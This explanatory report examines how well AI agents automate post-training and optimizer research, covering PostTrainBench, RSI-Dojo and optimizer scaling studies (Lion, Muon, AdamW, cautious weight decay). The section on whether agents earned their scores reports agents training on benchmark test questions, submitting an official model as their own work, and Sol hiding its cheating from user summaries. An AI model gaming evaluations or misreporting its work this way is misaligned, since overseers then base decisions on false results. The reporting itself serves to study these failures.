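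The same thing happens on other targets. Putting a few examples in the prompt raises the base models' score from 7.5 to 18.1 without any training, which is two thirds of the gain Opus 4.6 achieved in ten hours. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach the 30s fairly easily just by teaching models to follow instructions and format their answers. They thought that getting close to the official models would probably take harder methods, such as reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for correct answers) or distillation (training it on a stronger model's output). The newest agents have reached the level where Rank and colleagues expected further gains to require those harder methods.

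### Narrow targets and borrowed teachers

A high score does not by itself show that agents improve the training of leading models. The task must also resemble real work, the agent must have earned its score without cheating, and its skill must hold over long projects. The agent must come up with new ideas as well as apply known ones.

PostTrainBench resembles real work in that the agent has to find data, write the training code and recover from failures, but each run targets a single benchmark. One agent trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on BFCL, compared with 67% for Google's official version, and another run took SmolLM3-3B to 91%, compared with 84% for its official version. Rank and colleagues point out that the companies behind the official versions were training general assistants, which also have to chat, reason, write code and behave safely. Epoch AI, a research institute that republishes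 the leaderboard, says the combined score reflects broad competence at post-training, which is a fair description of the agent, although each model it produces is specialized.

Distillation makes these benchmarks even less like frontier training, because a company training the world's strongest model has no stronger model to copy. Companies can still use it for the smaller models they sell alongside their best ones. In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash trained its models on a larger model's answers in 10 of 28 runs, mostly for health advice and creative writing. It scored 36.4, while GPT-5.5, which never used a larger teacher, scored 27.8 in the same setting. The rules allow a teacher that runs on the agent's own machine, but Gao and colleagues warn that this may be a fairly simple way to raise a score.

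Gao and colleagues also showed that a weaker model can quickly learn to do well on this benchmark. They built 281 practice tasks, recorded stronger models working on them and kept 324 of the best sessions. Training on these sessions raised the score of a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters from 13.1 to 30.0, slightly above GPT-5.5's. Much of the early improvement in its runs came from correcting formats and from setting the marker that tells a model to stop writing, which other agents often left wrong. The practice tasks were much like the benchmark's own, so the higher score doesn't mean the Qwen model had become as good a researcher as GPT-5.5. Part of the score reflects good habits for this kind of task, which a model can learn from a few hundred examples.

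OpenAI has a test closer to its researchers' own work, built from 41 real bugs in the company's research experiments. Each bug took experienced researchers hours to days to fix. Sol and Terra did clearly better than GPT-5.5 but solved only some of the difficult ones. The Decoder also reports that Sol post-trained Luna, a smaller model in the same family, from a fairly loosely specified prompt. This is evidence of real use, but it comes from OpenAI itself and doesn't compare the result with what a human team would have produced.

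### Whether agents earned their scores

An agent can raise its score without making the model better at the skill being tested. Rank and colleagues used a language model to check each run's code and data for violations. In one expanded set of tests, it flagged 23 cases across five agents. In most of them, the agent had trained the model on the benchmark's own questions, either directly or with light alterations. After several failed attempts, one agent submitted the company's official model as its own work.

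Claude Opus 4.6, the top scorer, was also flagged most often for rule-breaking, with 12 flags in 84 runs. In one case it renamed functions in copied test problems but kept the logic. Rank and colleagues see a link between capability and rule-breaking. The link is uncertain, because Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 1.6 points lower and had no flags.

When the judge flags a run for cheating, the run receives the base model's score, which lowers the agent's ranking. But the judge can miss cheating and can flag innocent runs. Cheating is also sometimes hard to distinguish from error. For example, the public copy of BFCL has a portion labeled "train" that contains the test questions, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly trained on it. The same agent produced one of the study's best-known results, the 89% on BFCL with Gemma-3-4B. That run presumably passed the judge, since it would otherwise have received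 the base score, but an independent check matters more for it than for most runs.

An agent can overfit to the test without breaking the rules, by scoring its model on the target benchmark during the run and keeping the version that does best. OpenAI's revised MLE-bench similarly allows up to three submissions with feedback from the test set. Some of the improvement may then come from luck in choosing among versions, as in the program searches that adapted to their small proxy tasks.

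Stricter rules have not ended cheating. In July 2026, the PostTrainBench team released a version meant to make cheating harder. That same month, OpenAI reported in its system card that METR had found GPT-5.6 Sol cheating unusually often on METR's task suite. METR did not consider its estimate a robust measure of the model's ability because the result depended so much on how it treated the cheating attempts. OpenAI thinks the behavior may come from training the model to be persistent.

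The UK's AI Security Institute gave Sol machine-learning tasks with instructions to aim for impossibly good scores. In its private reasoning, Sol often described its strategy as cheating, then played down or omitted the cheating when summarizing its work for the user. This is a more serious problem for research than an inflated leaderboard score, because a team that reads only the summary may base its next experiments on a false result.

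### Long projects and expensive experiments

The RE-Bench results from 2024 suggested that agents gained less from extra time than people did. Some early PostTrainBench results suggest the same. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours, and several agents quit within two or three hours. When Rank and colleagues tried 20-hour runs, agents often stopped before the tenth hour.

Newer systems use the time better. TrainExplorer kept improving in the second half of its ten hours on all three targets where its developers tracked progress. They attribute this to its changing course more often. It changed its training objective or data source between training runs 37.5% of the time, compared with 9.5% for Claude Code. Ten hours is still short compared with a research project that lasts months, so none of these results settles whether agents can complete one.

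The amount of compute each experiment needs matters as much as the length of the project. *AutoLLMResearch* (Guo, Chawla and colleagues, 2026) argues that repeated trial and error doesn't work for models of 7 billion parameters or more, or for training on 20 billion tokens or more. One such run takes hundreds of GPU-hours, so a team can do only a few. The best settings may also change with scale, which means an agent has to reason from small experiments to a large one that it may run only once.

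Most benchmarks reward the final result and don't penalize failed attempts. Across the 28 PostTrainBench combinations, Gao and colleagues found that 112 of the 586 training rounds GPT-5.4 completed brought an improvement (19%), compared with 98 of 202 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (49%). A low success rate matters little when each round takes minutes on one GPU. But for a team that has only enough compute for five large runs, the success rate would probably be a better guide to an agent's usefulness than the final score.

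### Known methods and new ones

Success on the speedrunning benchmark requires no new idea, because people had already made every improvement the agents were trying to reproduce. PostTrainBench leaves room for invention, but agents have made little use of it. In the original study, every agent relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, which means training a model on sample answers. Only Claude agents tried reinforcement learning, always as a second stage after fine-tuning. Agents spent most of their effort choosing data and adjusting settings. GPT-5.6's system card similarly reports that Sol and Terra often settle on a narrow set of strategies and can't yet reliably carry out a full post-training recipe across different models and goals.

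TrainExplorer did better by giving its agents more of the existing literature. When its developers removed the planning stage that draws on the library of papers, its score on one base model fell from 37.8 to 32.5. Choosing the published method that suits a problem is a large part of human engineers' work, and an agent that does it well could speed up training without inventing anything. But its gains would depend on people or other agents continuing to produce new methods.

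Open-ended research also requires deciding which experiment would answer the question and whether the evidence supports the conclusion. An agent can get these decisions wrong even if it writes and runs all of the code correctly. The benchmarks don't measure this kind of judgment. On PostTrainBench, for example, a model that scores higher is better by definition.

The benchmarks therefore support the limited claim that agents using leading models can carry out well-defined engineering tasks that make up part of AI training, and that they have become much better at them within a year. Consistent with this, METR concluded, partly from incident reports that OpenAI had shared, that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. Agents could still speed up training considerably while people choose the research questions.

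### The purpose behind a score

A benchmark score measures how well an agent can improve training, regardless of the improvement's purpose. To raise a model's score on BFCL, an agent finds suitable data, trains the model, studies the model's mistakes and tries again. It could follow the same steps, with different data and a different evaluator, to make a model refuse dangerous requests more reliably. OpenAI's debugging test already mixes capability and safety work. Six of its tasks test whether a model can rediscover misaligned behavior or faulty training environments that the company found in its own experiments, and the rest concern ordinary research bugs.

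High scores make capability spillover more plausible in one respect, since an agent working for a safety team would have the skill to notice and use a better training method. They don't show how often such an agent would find one while looking for something else. All four benchmarks reward speed or task performance, so a gain on any of them isn't spillover in the strict sense.

The practice tasks used to train the Qwen model come a little closer. Gao and colleagues built them automatically, mostly from research papers that introduced datasets or benchmarks, and 14.6% of them (about 41) are safety tasks. An agent therefore practiced on tests designed to measure safety, and it got better at training models for mathematics, science and function calling. This is a possible route from safety research to capability, and one that the tests' creators may never have considered. Gao and colleagues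 report no version of the agent trained without the safety tasks, so it is unknown how much those tasks contributed.

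## Whether gains found in small tests hold at full scale

The models in PostTrainBench have at most 4 billion parameters, and the Lion search trained models with two or three layers. A discovery made in such a small test raises capability only if the gain transfers to the far larger runs that produce leading models, and often only part of the gain transfers. For example, the best new optimizers train a language model of about 100 million parameters up to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, but they train a model of about 1 billion parameters only 1.1 times as fast.

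*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) describes two ways to predict from small experiments whether a gain will hold at a larger scale. Researchers can assume that the effect is the same at every size, or they can measure how it changes across several small sizes and extend the trend. Both approaches have often worked, but only larger experiments can show whether the assumption or the trend still holds at larger sizes.

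### Four differences between a test and a real run

The most obvious difference between small tests and full-scale training is model size. The best learning rate usually falls as models grow, more so for some optimizers than for others. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) had to halve Lion's learning rate when they went from 124 million parameters to 210 million, while AdamW's stayed the same.

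A training setting that helps on one dataset can hurt on another. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that tuned a 5.8-million-parameter image classifier on a dataset with 10 classes, then moved to a 22-million-parameter model and a dataset with 100 classes. Mixup, a technique that blends pairs of training images and their labels, lowered accuracy by 0.68 percentage points on the first dataset but raised it by 0.77 points on the second. The effect of label smoothing, which makes the training labels slightly less certain, reversed in the same way. The paper attributes both reversals to the larger number of classes, although the model was also larger. The agent carried over its old settings and retested them only after a human told it to.

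An optimizer that is ahead early in training may not finish ahead. Semenov and colleagues found that SOAP, a recent human-designed optimizer, beat AdamW when training a 720-million-parameter model on about 16 billion tokens, but AdamW overtook it in longer runs. Loss curves can also cross near the end of a single run, when the learning rate falls, so comparing unfinished runs can give the wrong ranking.

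Hardware can affect which optimizer does best, even though an optimizer's formula is the same on every chip. Training on many chips takes large batches to keep them all busy, and optimizers rank differently at different batch sizes. Lion, for example, uses only the sign of its averaged gradient, which random noise can easily flip in a small batch. The AlphaEvolve team avoided most of the problems caused by differences in hardware by timing its candidates on the type of chip that trains Gemini.

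Small tests differ from full-scale training in other ways too, such as architecture and the length of text a model reads at once. The newer benchmark *OmniOpt* (2026) tests whether an optimizer's advantage on short texts carries over to long ones and to other architectures.

### How a badly tuned baseline produces a speedup

Some gains fail to transfer to full scale because they only reflected a poorly tuned baseline in the small test. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) list ten optimizers claimed to be faster than AdamW, eight of them by a factor of two. They then changed only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe from GPT-3, which made AdamW up to twice as fast on a model of about 100 million parameters. A paper that compared a new optimizer with the original recipe could therefore report a twofold speedup for a method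 no better than well-tuned AdamW.

To avoid this, Wen and colleagues tuned AdamW and ten other optimizers with equal care. They changed one setting at a time, kept the change if it lowered the final loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change met that threshold. They tuned each optimizer separately for six combinations of model size and data. Sharing settings would have been unfair even between similar optimizers. Lion, for instance, did best with a weight decay of about 0.6, compared with 0.1 for AdamW.

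They measured data in multiples of the Chinchilla ratio, about 20 tokens per parameter, which a 2022 study found to be the most efficient use of a fixed amount of compute. For each model size they fitted a curve to AdamW's final loss,

*L*(*D*) = *α* / *D*ᵇ + *β*

where *D* is the number of training tokens and *α*, *b* and *β* are fitted constants. When another optimizer reaches some loss with *D*(new) tokens, the curve gives the number that AdamW would need for the same loss, and

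speedup = *D*(AdamW) / *D*(new)

No optimizer in the main comparison, on models of up to 520 million parameters, had a speedup above about 1.4.

### Lion against a well-tuned AdamW

The table gives some of the final losses that Wen and colleagues measured on English web text. Lower is better.

| Parameters | Training tokens | AdamW | Lion | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | 2 billion | 3.529 | 3.552 | 3.464 |
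| 130 million | 21 billion | 3.262 | 3.252 | 3.240 |
| 300 million | 6 billion | 3.264 | 3.268 | 3.224 |
| 300 million | 48 billion | 3.043 | 3.046 | 3.032 |
| 520 million | 10 billion | 3.110 | 3.108 | 3.073 |
| 520 million | 85 billion | 2.913 | 2.915 | 2.900 |

AdamW usually does slightly better than Lion. It had the lower loss in nine of the 12 combinations of model size and data, Lion had the lower loss in two, and they tied in one. The largest gap, 0.023 in AdamW's favor, came from the smallest model and the shortest run. Wen and colleagues put Lion's slowdown at 5% at most and write that its disadvantage grows with model size. But the gap in final loss doesn't clearly grow, averaging about 0.004 at 300 million parameters and 0.003 at 520 million. They did not test Lion on their largest model, with 1.2 billion parameters.

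Semenov and colleagues got less favorable results for Lion. They trained 2,900 models, using about 30,000 GPU-hours, and found that its performance depended heavily on the setup. With 124 million parameters and batches of 16,000 tokens, Lion did poorly. It improved with batches of 131,000 tokens, and beat AdamW when they also lengthened the warmup, the opening phase when the learning rate rises to its peak. But at 720 million parameters, it fell behind AdamW even with batches of a million tokens.

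The two studies therefore differ on how far Lion falls behind at the larger sizes, and tuning may be part of the reason. Wen and colleagues found that Lion needs unusually strong weight decay, while Semenov and colleagues recommend a weight decay of 0.1 for long runs with most optimizers. Neither study found evidence that Lion trains language models substantially faster than AdamW. This agrees with the Lion team's own largest language-model runs, in which perplexity was no better than the baseline's.

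Lion's lower memory use does hold at any model size, because it follows from the update rule. An optimizer that nearly matches AdamW's loss with less memory is still more efficient, but the gain is smaller than the fivefold compute saving that made Lion famous.

### Muon

The human-designed Muon does better in these tests than the machine-discovered Lion. AdamW and Lion update each weight separately, while Muon, SOAP and a few other optimizers transform the update for a whole weight matrix at once. On models of up to 520 million parameters, Wen and colleagues found that the matrix-based optimizers were all about 1.3 times as fast as AdamW, while those that handle weights separately averaged less than 1.2 times.

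The lead over AdamW shrank in a larger model. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon and SOAP were only about 1.1 times as fast as AdamW, as was Nesterov AdamW, a small modification of Adam from 2016. The lower loss also no longer led to better benchmark results. After training on 193 billion tokens, the AdamW model averaged 67.15% over ten tests of language understanding, compared with 66.98% for the Muon model.

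Wen and colleagues also fitted formulas that predict each optimizer's loss from model size and data. For a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 140 billion tokens (the Chinchilla ratio), the published formulas predict roughly a tie, with a loss of 2.573 for Muon and 2.571 for AdamW. That model would be nearly six times the size of the largest one the team trained. Wen and colleagues report that Muon should end up slightly worse at this scale, but the difference of 0.002 is smaller than the typical error of either fit, 0.003 for AdamW and 0.005 for Muon.

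Semenov and colleagues rank the optimizers differently, with AdEMAMix and MARS, two methods that handle weights separately, beating Muon. AdEMAMix adds a second, slower running average of the gradient to AdamW, and MARS reduces noise in the gradient. Wen and colleagues think most of the disagreement comes from batch size. They used 128 TPU chips, with about as much computing power as 12 H100 GPUs, and needed batches of at least 400,000 tokens to use them efficiently. Semenov and colleagues seem to have used between one and eight H100s, and they did their most thorough tuning with much smaller batches. Methods that average out noise help most when batches are small and gradients are noisy. Learning rates also differed, so batch size is probably not the whole explanation, but each ranking may still be right for the hardware used.

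Developers of large language models have also adopted Muon more than Lion. Wen and colleagues describe AdamW as still the standard for real pretraining runs in 2025, with one notable exception, Kimi K2, a very large model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot trained it with a variant of Muon, having earlier claimed that Muon was twice as fast as AdamW based on tests at the Chinchilla ratio only. Kimi K2 shows that a form of Muon works far beyond 1.2 billion parameters, but it doesn't show how much Muon helped, because that would take a second run of the same size with AdamW. Lion's best-documented large-scale use is still Google's model for predicting ad clicks.

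### A 1.4-fold gain that shrinks to 1.1

Suppose a search finds an optimizer that is 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on a model with 130 million parameters, meaning that it reaches the same loss with 29% fewer training tokens (1 − 1/1.4). The developer now wants to train a model with 1.2 billion parameters, for which AdamW would need 193 billion tokens. If the speedup held, the new optimizer would need 138 billion tokens, a saving of 55 billion. If the speedup shrank to 1.1, as the measured gains did, it would need 175 billion, a saving of about 18 billion, or 9%.

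The saving in time may be smaller still, because the 1.1x speedup is measured in tokens. Optimizers such as Muon do more arithmetic at each step, though according to Wen and colleagues a good implementation keeps the overhead below 10%. If each step takes 5% longer, the speedup in time is 1.1/1.05, or about 1.05x, and at 10% it disappears.

The speedup at larger sizes is hard to predict because two measurements can fit different curves equally well. When the model in this example grew about ninefold, the speedup fell from 1.4 to 1.1. If it keeps falling by 0.3 with each ninefold increase, it reaches 1, meaning no gain, at about 2.5 billion parameters. If the part above 1 instead shrinks to a quarter each time, the speedup is 1.025 at 11 billion parameters and 1.006 at 100 billion. This matters to a large developer because a speedup of 1.025 cuts training time by about 2.4%, more than twice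 the 1% that AlphaEvolve cut from Gemini's.

### What is known about changes found by agents

The best evidence that autoresearch's gains hold at larger scale is still Karpathy's own test, in which changes found on a 12-layer model cut the training time of a 24-layer model by 11%. Together, the changes still helped when the model's depth doubled. The test doesn't show whether the gain shrank, because that would require the same measurement on the 12-layer model. The 24-layer model, which trains in about two hours, is also a proxy for the models that companies sell.

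Another agent found a change that has been tested independently over a wider range of model sizes. The agent that Zimmer and colleagues asked to improve Muon did so partly by adding weight decay, which it tested on a 124-million-parameter model. Semenov and colleagues had already compared Muon with and without weight decay on its matrices at 124, 210 and 720 million parameters, and the version with weight decay was much better at all three sizes. The agent's finding would therefore probably have transferred to a model about six times larger, but the evidence for this exists only because people had already made the same change.

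Nobody has published a comparable test for most agent discoveries. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) objects that research on these systems mainly measures progress within a single problem and rarely tests whether what an agent has learned helps with the next one. The risk is the same meta-overfitting seen in the Lion search, where programs kept improving on the proxy task while getting worse on a larger one. A loop that keeps every change that lowers the loss on one model and one dataset cannot detect this.

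*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* recommends that the system record the model and data on which it tested each finding, and retest the most important findings whenever either changes. Zimmer and colleagues instruct their agent to test ideas in stages, from quick checks to full benchmarks. Staged testing catches changes that stop working at the next size up, but it also discards any change that helps only at larger sizes.

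### Learning from cheap runs how to set expensive ones

Another option is to predict how the best settings change with scale, which people already do with fitted curves. Wen and colleagues tuned each optimizer in 12 small-scale setups, fitted a formula for how each important setting depends on model size and data, and used it to choose settings for the 1.2-billion-parameter model. They checked the method for AdamW with a full search at that size, and the predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best.

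A formula like this works only if the trend is smooth and the list of settings is the same at every size. AutoLLMResearch, which Guo and colleagues presented in May 2026, is meant for cases where these conditions fail. For example, the range of sensible layer counts differs between small and large models. The system trains a language model to analyze the results of experiments that use little compute, reason about the trend and propose settings for an experiment that uses much more.

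Training such an agent on real large runs would be far too expensive, so Guo and colleagues collected the results of finished experiments that had used more than a million GPU-hours in total. When the agent proposes a configuration, the software looks up that run's result and returns it within seconds. The collection covers choices of model architecture, pretraining settings (such as learning rate and batch size), reinforcement learning settings, and the mixture of training data.

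The team sorted the experiments by scale into low, medium and high. During training, the agent is given the best configurations from the low group and has to find good ones for an experiment in the medium group, with a limited number of tries. It learns first from examples of successful attempts, then through reinforcement learning, which rewards it based on how good its choices were. In the final test, it is given results from the medium group and has to choose configurations for the high group, which was not part of its training. Because every training example involves a step up in scale, the agent can't do well by memorizing the best small-scale configuration.

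Guo and colleagues report that the trained agent outperformed the methods they compared it with, in experiments with models of up to 7 billion parameters or up to 20 billion training tokens. These runs are expensive for a university but small for a leading company. The increase in scale is also modest, going in one example from at most 3 billion parameters to 7 billion. Because the agent can choose only configurations that someone has already run, it can't discover a new optimizer. But it could help find the best settings for new optimizers at sizes where tuning is too expensive, and not knowing those settings holds new optimizers back.

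### Which improvements small tests can find

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, asked whether the improvements of the past decade helped equally at every scale. They describe an improvement by a function *f*(*C*), where the new method needs compute *C*/*f*(*C*) to match the old method's performance at compute *C*. If *f* is constant, a small test correctly predicts the gain in a large run. If *f* falls as compute grows, as it did for Muon, a small test overstates the gain, and if *f* rises, a small test understates it.

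The first experiments removed modern features from a small transformer one at a time. Most of these features, such as better activation functions and normalization, each improved training efficiency by less than a factor of 2. The gains also overlapped. All the changes together, including the switch to the transformer itself, made training 7.9 times as efficient at a very small scale, although multiplying the individual gains would have predicted 21.7 times. Adding up the gains from 20 separate agent experiments could overestimate the total in the same way.

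They then compared how models with and without these features improved as compute increased. Removing four of the features added since 2017 barely changed the trend, so *f* was roughly constant for that group. The choice between Adam and simple gradient descent also seemed to matter equally at every scale they tried. This doesn't contradict Muon's shrinking gains, since the comparison used different optimizers and smaller sizes, but it means the same decline can't be assumed for every optimizer.

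By contrast, the gain from switching to the transformer grew with scale. The transformer replaced the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss (the match with the earlier 7.9 is a coincidence) and 29 times as much to reach a lower loss. Extrapolating this trend to the compute budgets of 2023 gives a factor of about 350.

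Their other example is a rule, drawn from small tests, for dividing extra compute between model size and data. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI advised developers to use most of the extra compute for larger models and less for more data. The Chinchilla study found in 2022 that model size and data should grow equally, and later work traced the error partly to the small size of the models in the original experiments. The two rules perform almost equally well in the range those experiments covered, but Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the newer rule is 3.7 times as efficient at 2023 compute budgets.

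They estimate that these two changes account for 88% of the progress they could explain between 2012 and 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. That figure depends on a long extrapolation, because their transformers had at most 29 million parameters. They acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might have narrowed the gap with transformers. They also had to leave out or borrow estimates for several sources of progress, including better data. Their total improvement is 3,360-fold, well short of the 22,000-fold gain that *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated for the same period.

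If Gundlach and colleagues are broadly right, searches that use small training runs are good at finding improvements whose value is about the same at every scale, and most of those improvements are small. A five-minute run on one H100 performs roughly 10¹⁷ operations, about 100,000 times fewer than the 2023 compute budgets in their calculation. If an agent had written a working transformer, a series of such runs would probably have shown that it was an improvement, but would have greatly understated the gain. The same search could hardly have found the Chinchilla rule, because the rule's benefit appears only in larger runs. It would also have discarded any method that does worse in small models and better in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility of such methods but give no confirmed example.

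More agents wouldn't remove this limit, because the missing evidence comes from large runs. Developers who can afford many medium-sized and large experiments are therefore better able to find the improvements that grow with scale, and they also gain the most from using them.

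## Whether a discovered improvement brings understanding, and whether understanding brings improvement

Engineers could use Lion as soon as the program search had found it, although nobody could yet explain why it worked. In strict spillover, an explanation of something about training comes first and then helps produce a more capable model. Lion's history includes some of each, because people later worked out what its update rule does and used that understanding to design other optimizers.

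### What problem Lion solves

Theorists were wary of Lion. Its parts were familiar, but it didn't belong to any class of optimizer they understood. In *A Lyapunov Analysis of the Lion Optimizer*, Liu recalls that his group at the University of Texas at Austin did not believe at first that Lion was the right algorithm, and tried hard to find more principled variants.

The group ended up proving that the rule makes sense as it is. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Lion Secretly Solves a Constrained Optimization*, showed that Lion with weight decay *λ* solves this problem:

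minimize the loss, subject to |*w*| ≤ 1/*λ* for every weight *w*

With *λ* = 0.5, for example, every weight has to end up between −2 and 2. The limit comes directly from the update rule, which can be written as

*w*(new) = (1 − *ηλ*)*w* − *η* × sign(*c*)

The sign term moves a weight by at most *η*, while weight decay moves it by *ηλ*|*w*|. Decay is stronger when |*w*| is above 1/*λ*, so a weight above that limit shrinks whatever the gradient is. A weight within the limit stays within it, because its new size is at most (1 − *ηλ*)/*λ* + *η*, which equals 1/*λ*.

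Suppose that *η* = 0.0001, *λ* = 0.5 and a weight of 3 has a gradient that pushes it upwards. Its new value is 3 − 0.0001 × (−1 + 1.5), or 2.99995. This step multiplies the weight's excess over the limit of 2 by 1 − *ηλ*, and each later step shrinks the excess by at least the same proportion. At this rate the excess takes about 14,000 steps to halve, but most weights start well inside the limit.

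It is harder to show that Lion minimizes the loss inside the limit. With momentum, the loss can rise for a while, just as a ball rolling through a valley climbs the far side. Friction still reduces the ball's total energy, which is its potential energy plus its kinetic energy. Mathematicians call a quantity that can only fall like this a Lyapunov function. For ordinary momentum, the loss plus half the squared momentum is one. Chen, Liu and colleagues found a more complicated one for Lion. It falls as long as the steps are small, and its lowest point is also the lowest point of the loss within the limit.

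Weight decay doesn't spoil the result, because near a minimum the sign term can cancel it. If *λ* = 0.5 and the best value of a weight is 0.4, decay pulls the weight with a strength of 0.2. The weight stays at 0.4 if the sign is −1 in 60% of steps and +1 in 40%, because the sign then averages −0.2.

The theorem identifies the problem that Lion solves, but it doesn't show that Lion solves it faster than AdamW or that the resulting models do better on new data. *Cautious Weight Decay* (Chen, Li et al., 2025) reports that a similar analysis suggests the same limit of 1/*λ* for AdamW, although nobody has a Lyapunov function to prove it. The limit alone therefore can't explain why the two optimizers perform differently at the same *λ*.

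### What the theory made possible

The proof also works for a family of optimizers that replace the sign function with another function. Chen, Li and Liu (2025) showed in *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* that Muon belongs to this family. With weight decay *λ*, Muon keeps the largest singular value of each weight matrix at or below 1/*λ*, so the matrix can't stretch any vector by more than that factor. A theory that people developed to explain a machine-discovered optimizer thus helped explain a human-designed one.

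The same kind of analysis led to two small changes that improve other optimizers. One, introduced by Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) in *Cautious Optimizers*, is to skip the update for any weight where the proposed step and the current gradient have opposite signs. They used a Lyapunov argument to show that this preserves the convergence guarantee, and they report consistent speedups in pretraining.

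Cautious weight decay builds more directly on the Lion result. If ordinary weight decay imposes a hidden limit on the weights, the optimizer isn't quite minimizing the loss that the developer chose. The new version applies decay to a weight only when the optimizer's step is shrinking that weight. This removes the hidden limit and takes one line of code. The table gives the final validation loss of a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on 100 billion tokens.

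| Weight decay | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.70 | 2.62 |
| Standard, tuned | 2.65 | 2.51 |
| Cautious | 2.56 | 2.42 |
| Random, as sparse as cautious decay | 2.82 | 2.73 |

The last row is meant to rule out the possibility that cautious decay helps only because it applies less decay. But random decay did worse than both full decay and no decay, which is odd, since one would expect a result between the two. The gain was also much smaller for a 338-million-parameter model with less training data per parameter, where cautious decay lowered AdamW's loss from 3.014 to 3.006. Chen, Li and colleagues found some gain at every size up to 2 billion parameters, so the evidence that cautious decay helps is stronger than the evidence for how much it helps.

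People seem to be using cautious weight decay. Documentation on the site Mintlify lists it as a step in the version of Muon used by nanochat, the project on which Karpathy ran autoresearch.

In this sequence, understanding did lead to improvement, and three of the people who worked on the Lion theory also worked on cautious weight decay. But this isn't strict spillover, because better training was one of the 2024 paper's aims from the start. The paper described the lack of a theory as limiting the chances of improving Lion.

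### How much of a search is tuning

A theory of Lion was useful because the search had found a new rule. Other searches may leave less to explain if their gains come from better constants or from techniques already in the language model's training data.

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of four open systems that work much like AlphaEvolve. The runs used five language models and covered six mathematical tasks and ten programming-contest problems. Each run had 100 rounds of edits.

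The most common kind of edit changed a constant. To see how much tuning could achieve alone, the team took programs from the middle of runs, kept their structure, and used a standard tuning method to try 24 settings of the constants. On the mathematical tasks, the tuned program matched or beat the best program from the full run in 13 of 15 comparisons. In one geometry problem, the full run reached a score of 0.521, while an earlier program scored 0.886 after tuning.

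Edits that changed a program's architecture still had 1.55 times the odds of a better score, and edits that added an outside software library had 3.58 times the odds. However, the library edits were the only category where the automatic labels failed a human check.

These findings can be reconciled with the Lion search if new structure matters most early in a search and tuning matters more later. The Lion team found that tuning the constants of AdamW, its starting point, did clearly worse than evolving new programs, but Pelleriti and colleagues tuned programs whose structure had already evolved.

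The searches were also wasteful. About 30% of the lines of code the models added were identical to lines they had deleted earlier in the same lineage, and this share grew over time in 118 of the 121 runs. The best program typically had only four to six ancestors, so most of the 100 rounds contributed nothing to it. However, none of the tasks involved training a model, and AlphaEvolve wasn't among the systems studied.

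### Prior knowledge and feedback

A second study from May 2026, *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (Redko, Ivanova and colleagues), tested how well the language models inside such loops learn from the results of earlier attempts when their prior knowledge is little help.

In one experiment, language models each had 50 attempts to find the lowest point of an unknown function. They competed with CMA-ES, a classical method that keeps revising its estimate of where good solutions lie. On functions with many low points, where heading for the nearest one was often good enough, the language models won 82 of 100 contests on average. On problems based on physical systems, where the best solutions were isolated, they won 40 of 100. The models tended to refine their best attempt so far and leave much of the space unexplored.

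Another experiment was closer to the tiling problem that AlphaEvolve solved. It compared models with an ordinary automatic tuner at optimizing kernels in TVM IR, a less common language for such programs. The models and the tuner performed about equally on standard matrix sizes. On small, unusual sizes, the tuner's kernel was faster in 65 to 71% of cases, depending on the model.

When the team then asked models for CUDA kernels, telling them the exact sizes made no measurable difference. For matrix multiplication, three parameter values accounted for up to 78% of the kernels, whatever the size, and such fixed choices could make a kernel up to 1.76 times slower than necessary. AlphaEvolve was less prone to this weakness because its evaluator timed each tiling rule on many real matrix shapes, so a rule that ignored the shape would have scored badly.

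Redko and colleagues conclude that performance depends more on a model's earlier training than on feedback during the search. They acknowledge that their CUDA and TVM tasks also differed in form, so the comparison doesn't prove that familiarity with the language caused the difference in performance. They tested only open models, and stronger models may explore better.

If the conclusion holds for AI training, agents will often succeed by identifying a known technique that a recipe lacks. The missing regularization in nanochat and the missing weight decay in Muon are examples. Such discoveries are useful but leave theorists little to explain.

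### Results that people can read

People can learn more from a search when its result is short, like AlphaEvolve's rule for assigning jobs in Google's data centers, −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*).

An engineer can work out this rule's choices by hand. If a job would take 1% of a machine's free processor capacity (*c*) and 20% of its free memory (*m*), the machine's score is −20.26. On a machine with the same free memory but a tenth of the free processor capacity, the score is −2.8. The second score is higher, so the rule sends the job to that machine and leaves the first free for work that needs its processors. Novikov and colleagues give interpretability as one reason for choosing AlphaEvolve over a neural network trained by reinforcement learning.

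Readable code also makes it easier to see how much of a discovery is new. *Learning Virtual Machine Scheduling in Cloud Computing through Language Agents* (2025) compares scheduling rules written by a language model with published ones. One of the model's rules rewards tight fits, as classical bin-packing methods do. Another uses a weighted sum of processor and memory use, with weights that adapt to imbalance. The paper describes only one rule as innovative, a penalty curve with several thresholds.

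VeLO, which Google researchers presented in 2022, is an optimizer that is itself a neural network. People can run it, but they can't read its weights as a short rule like Lion's.

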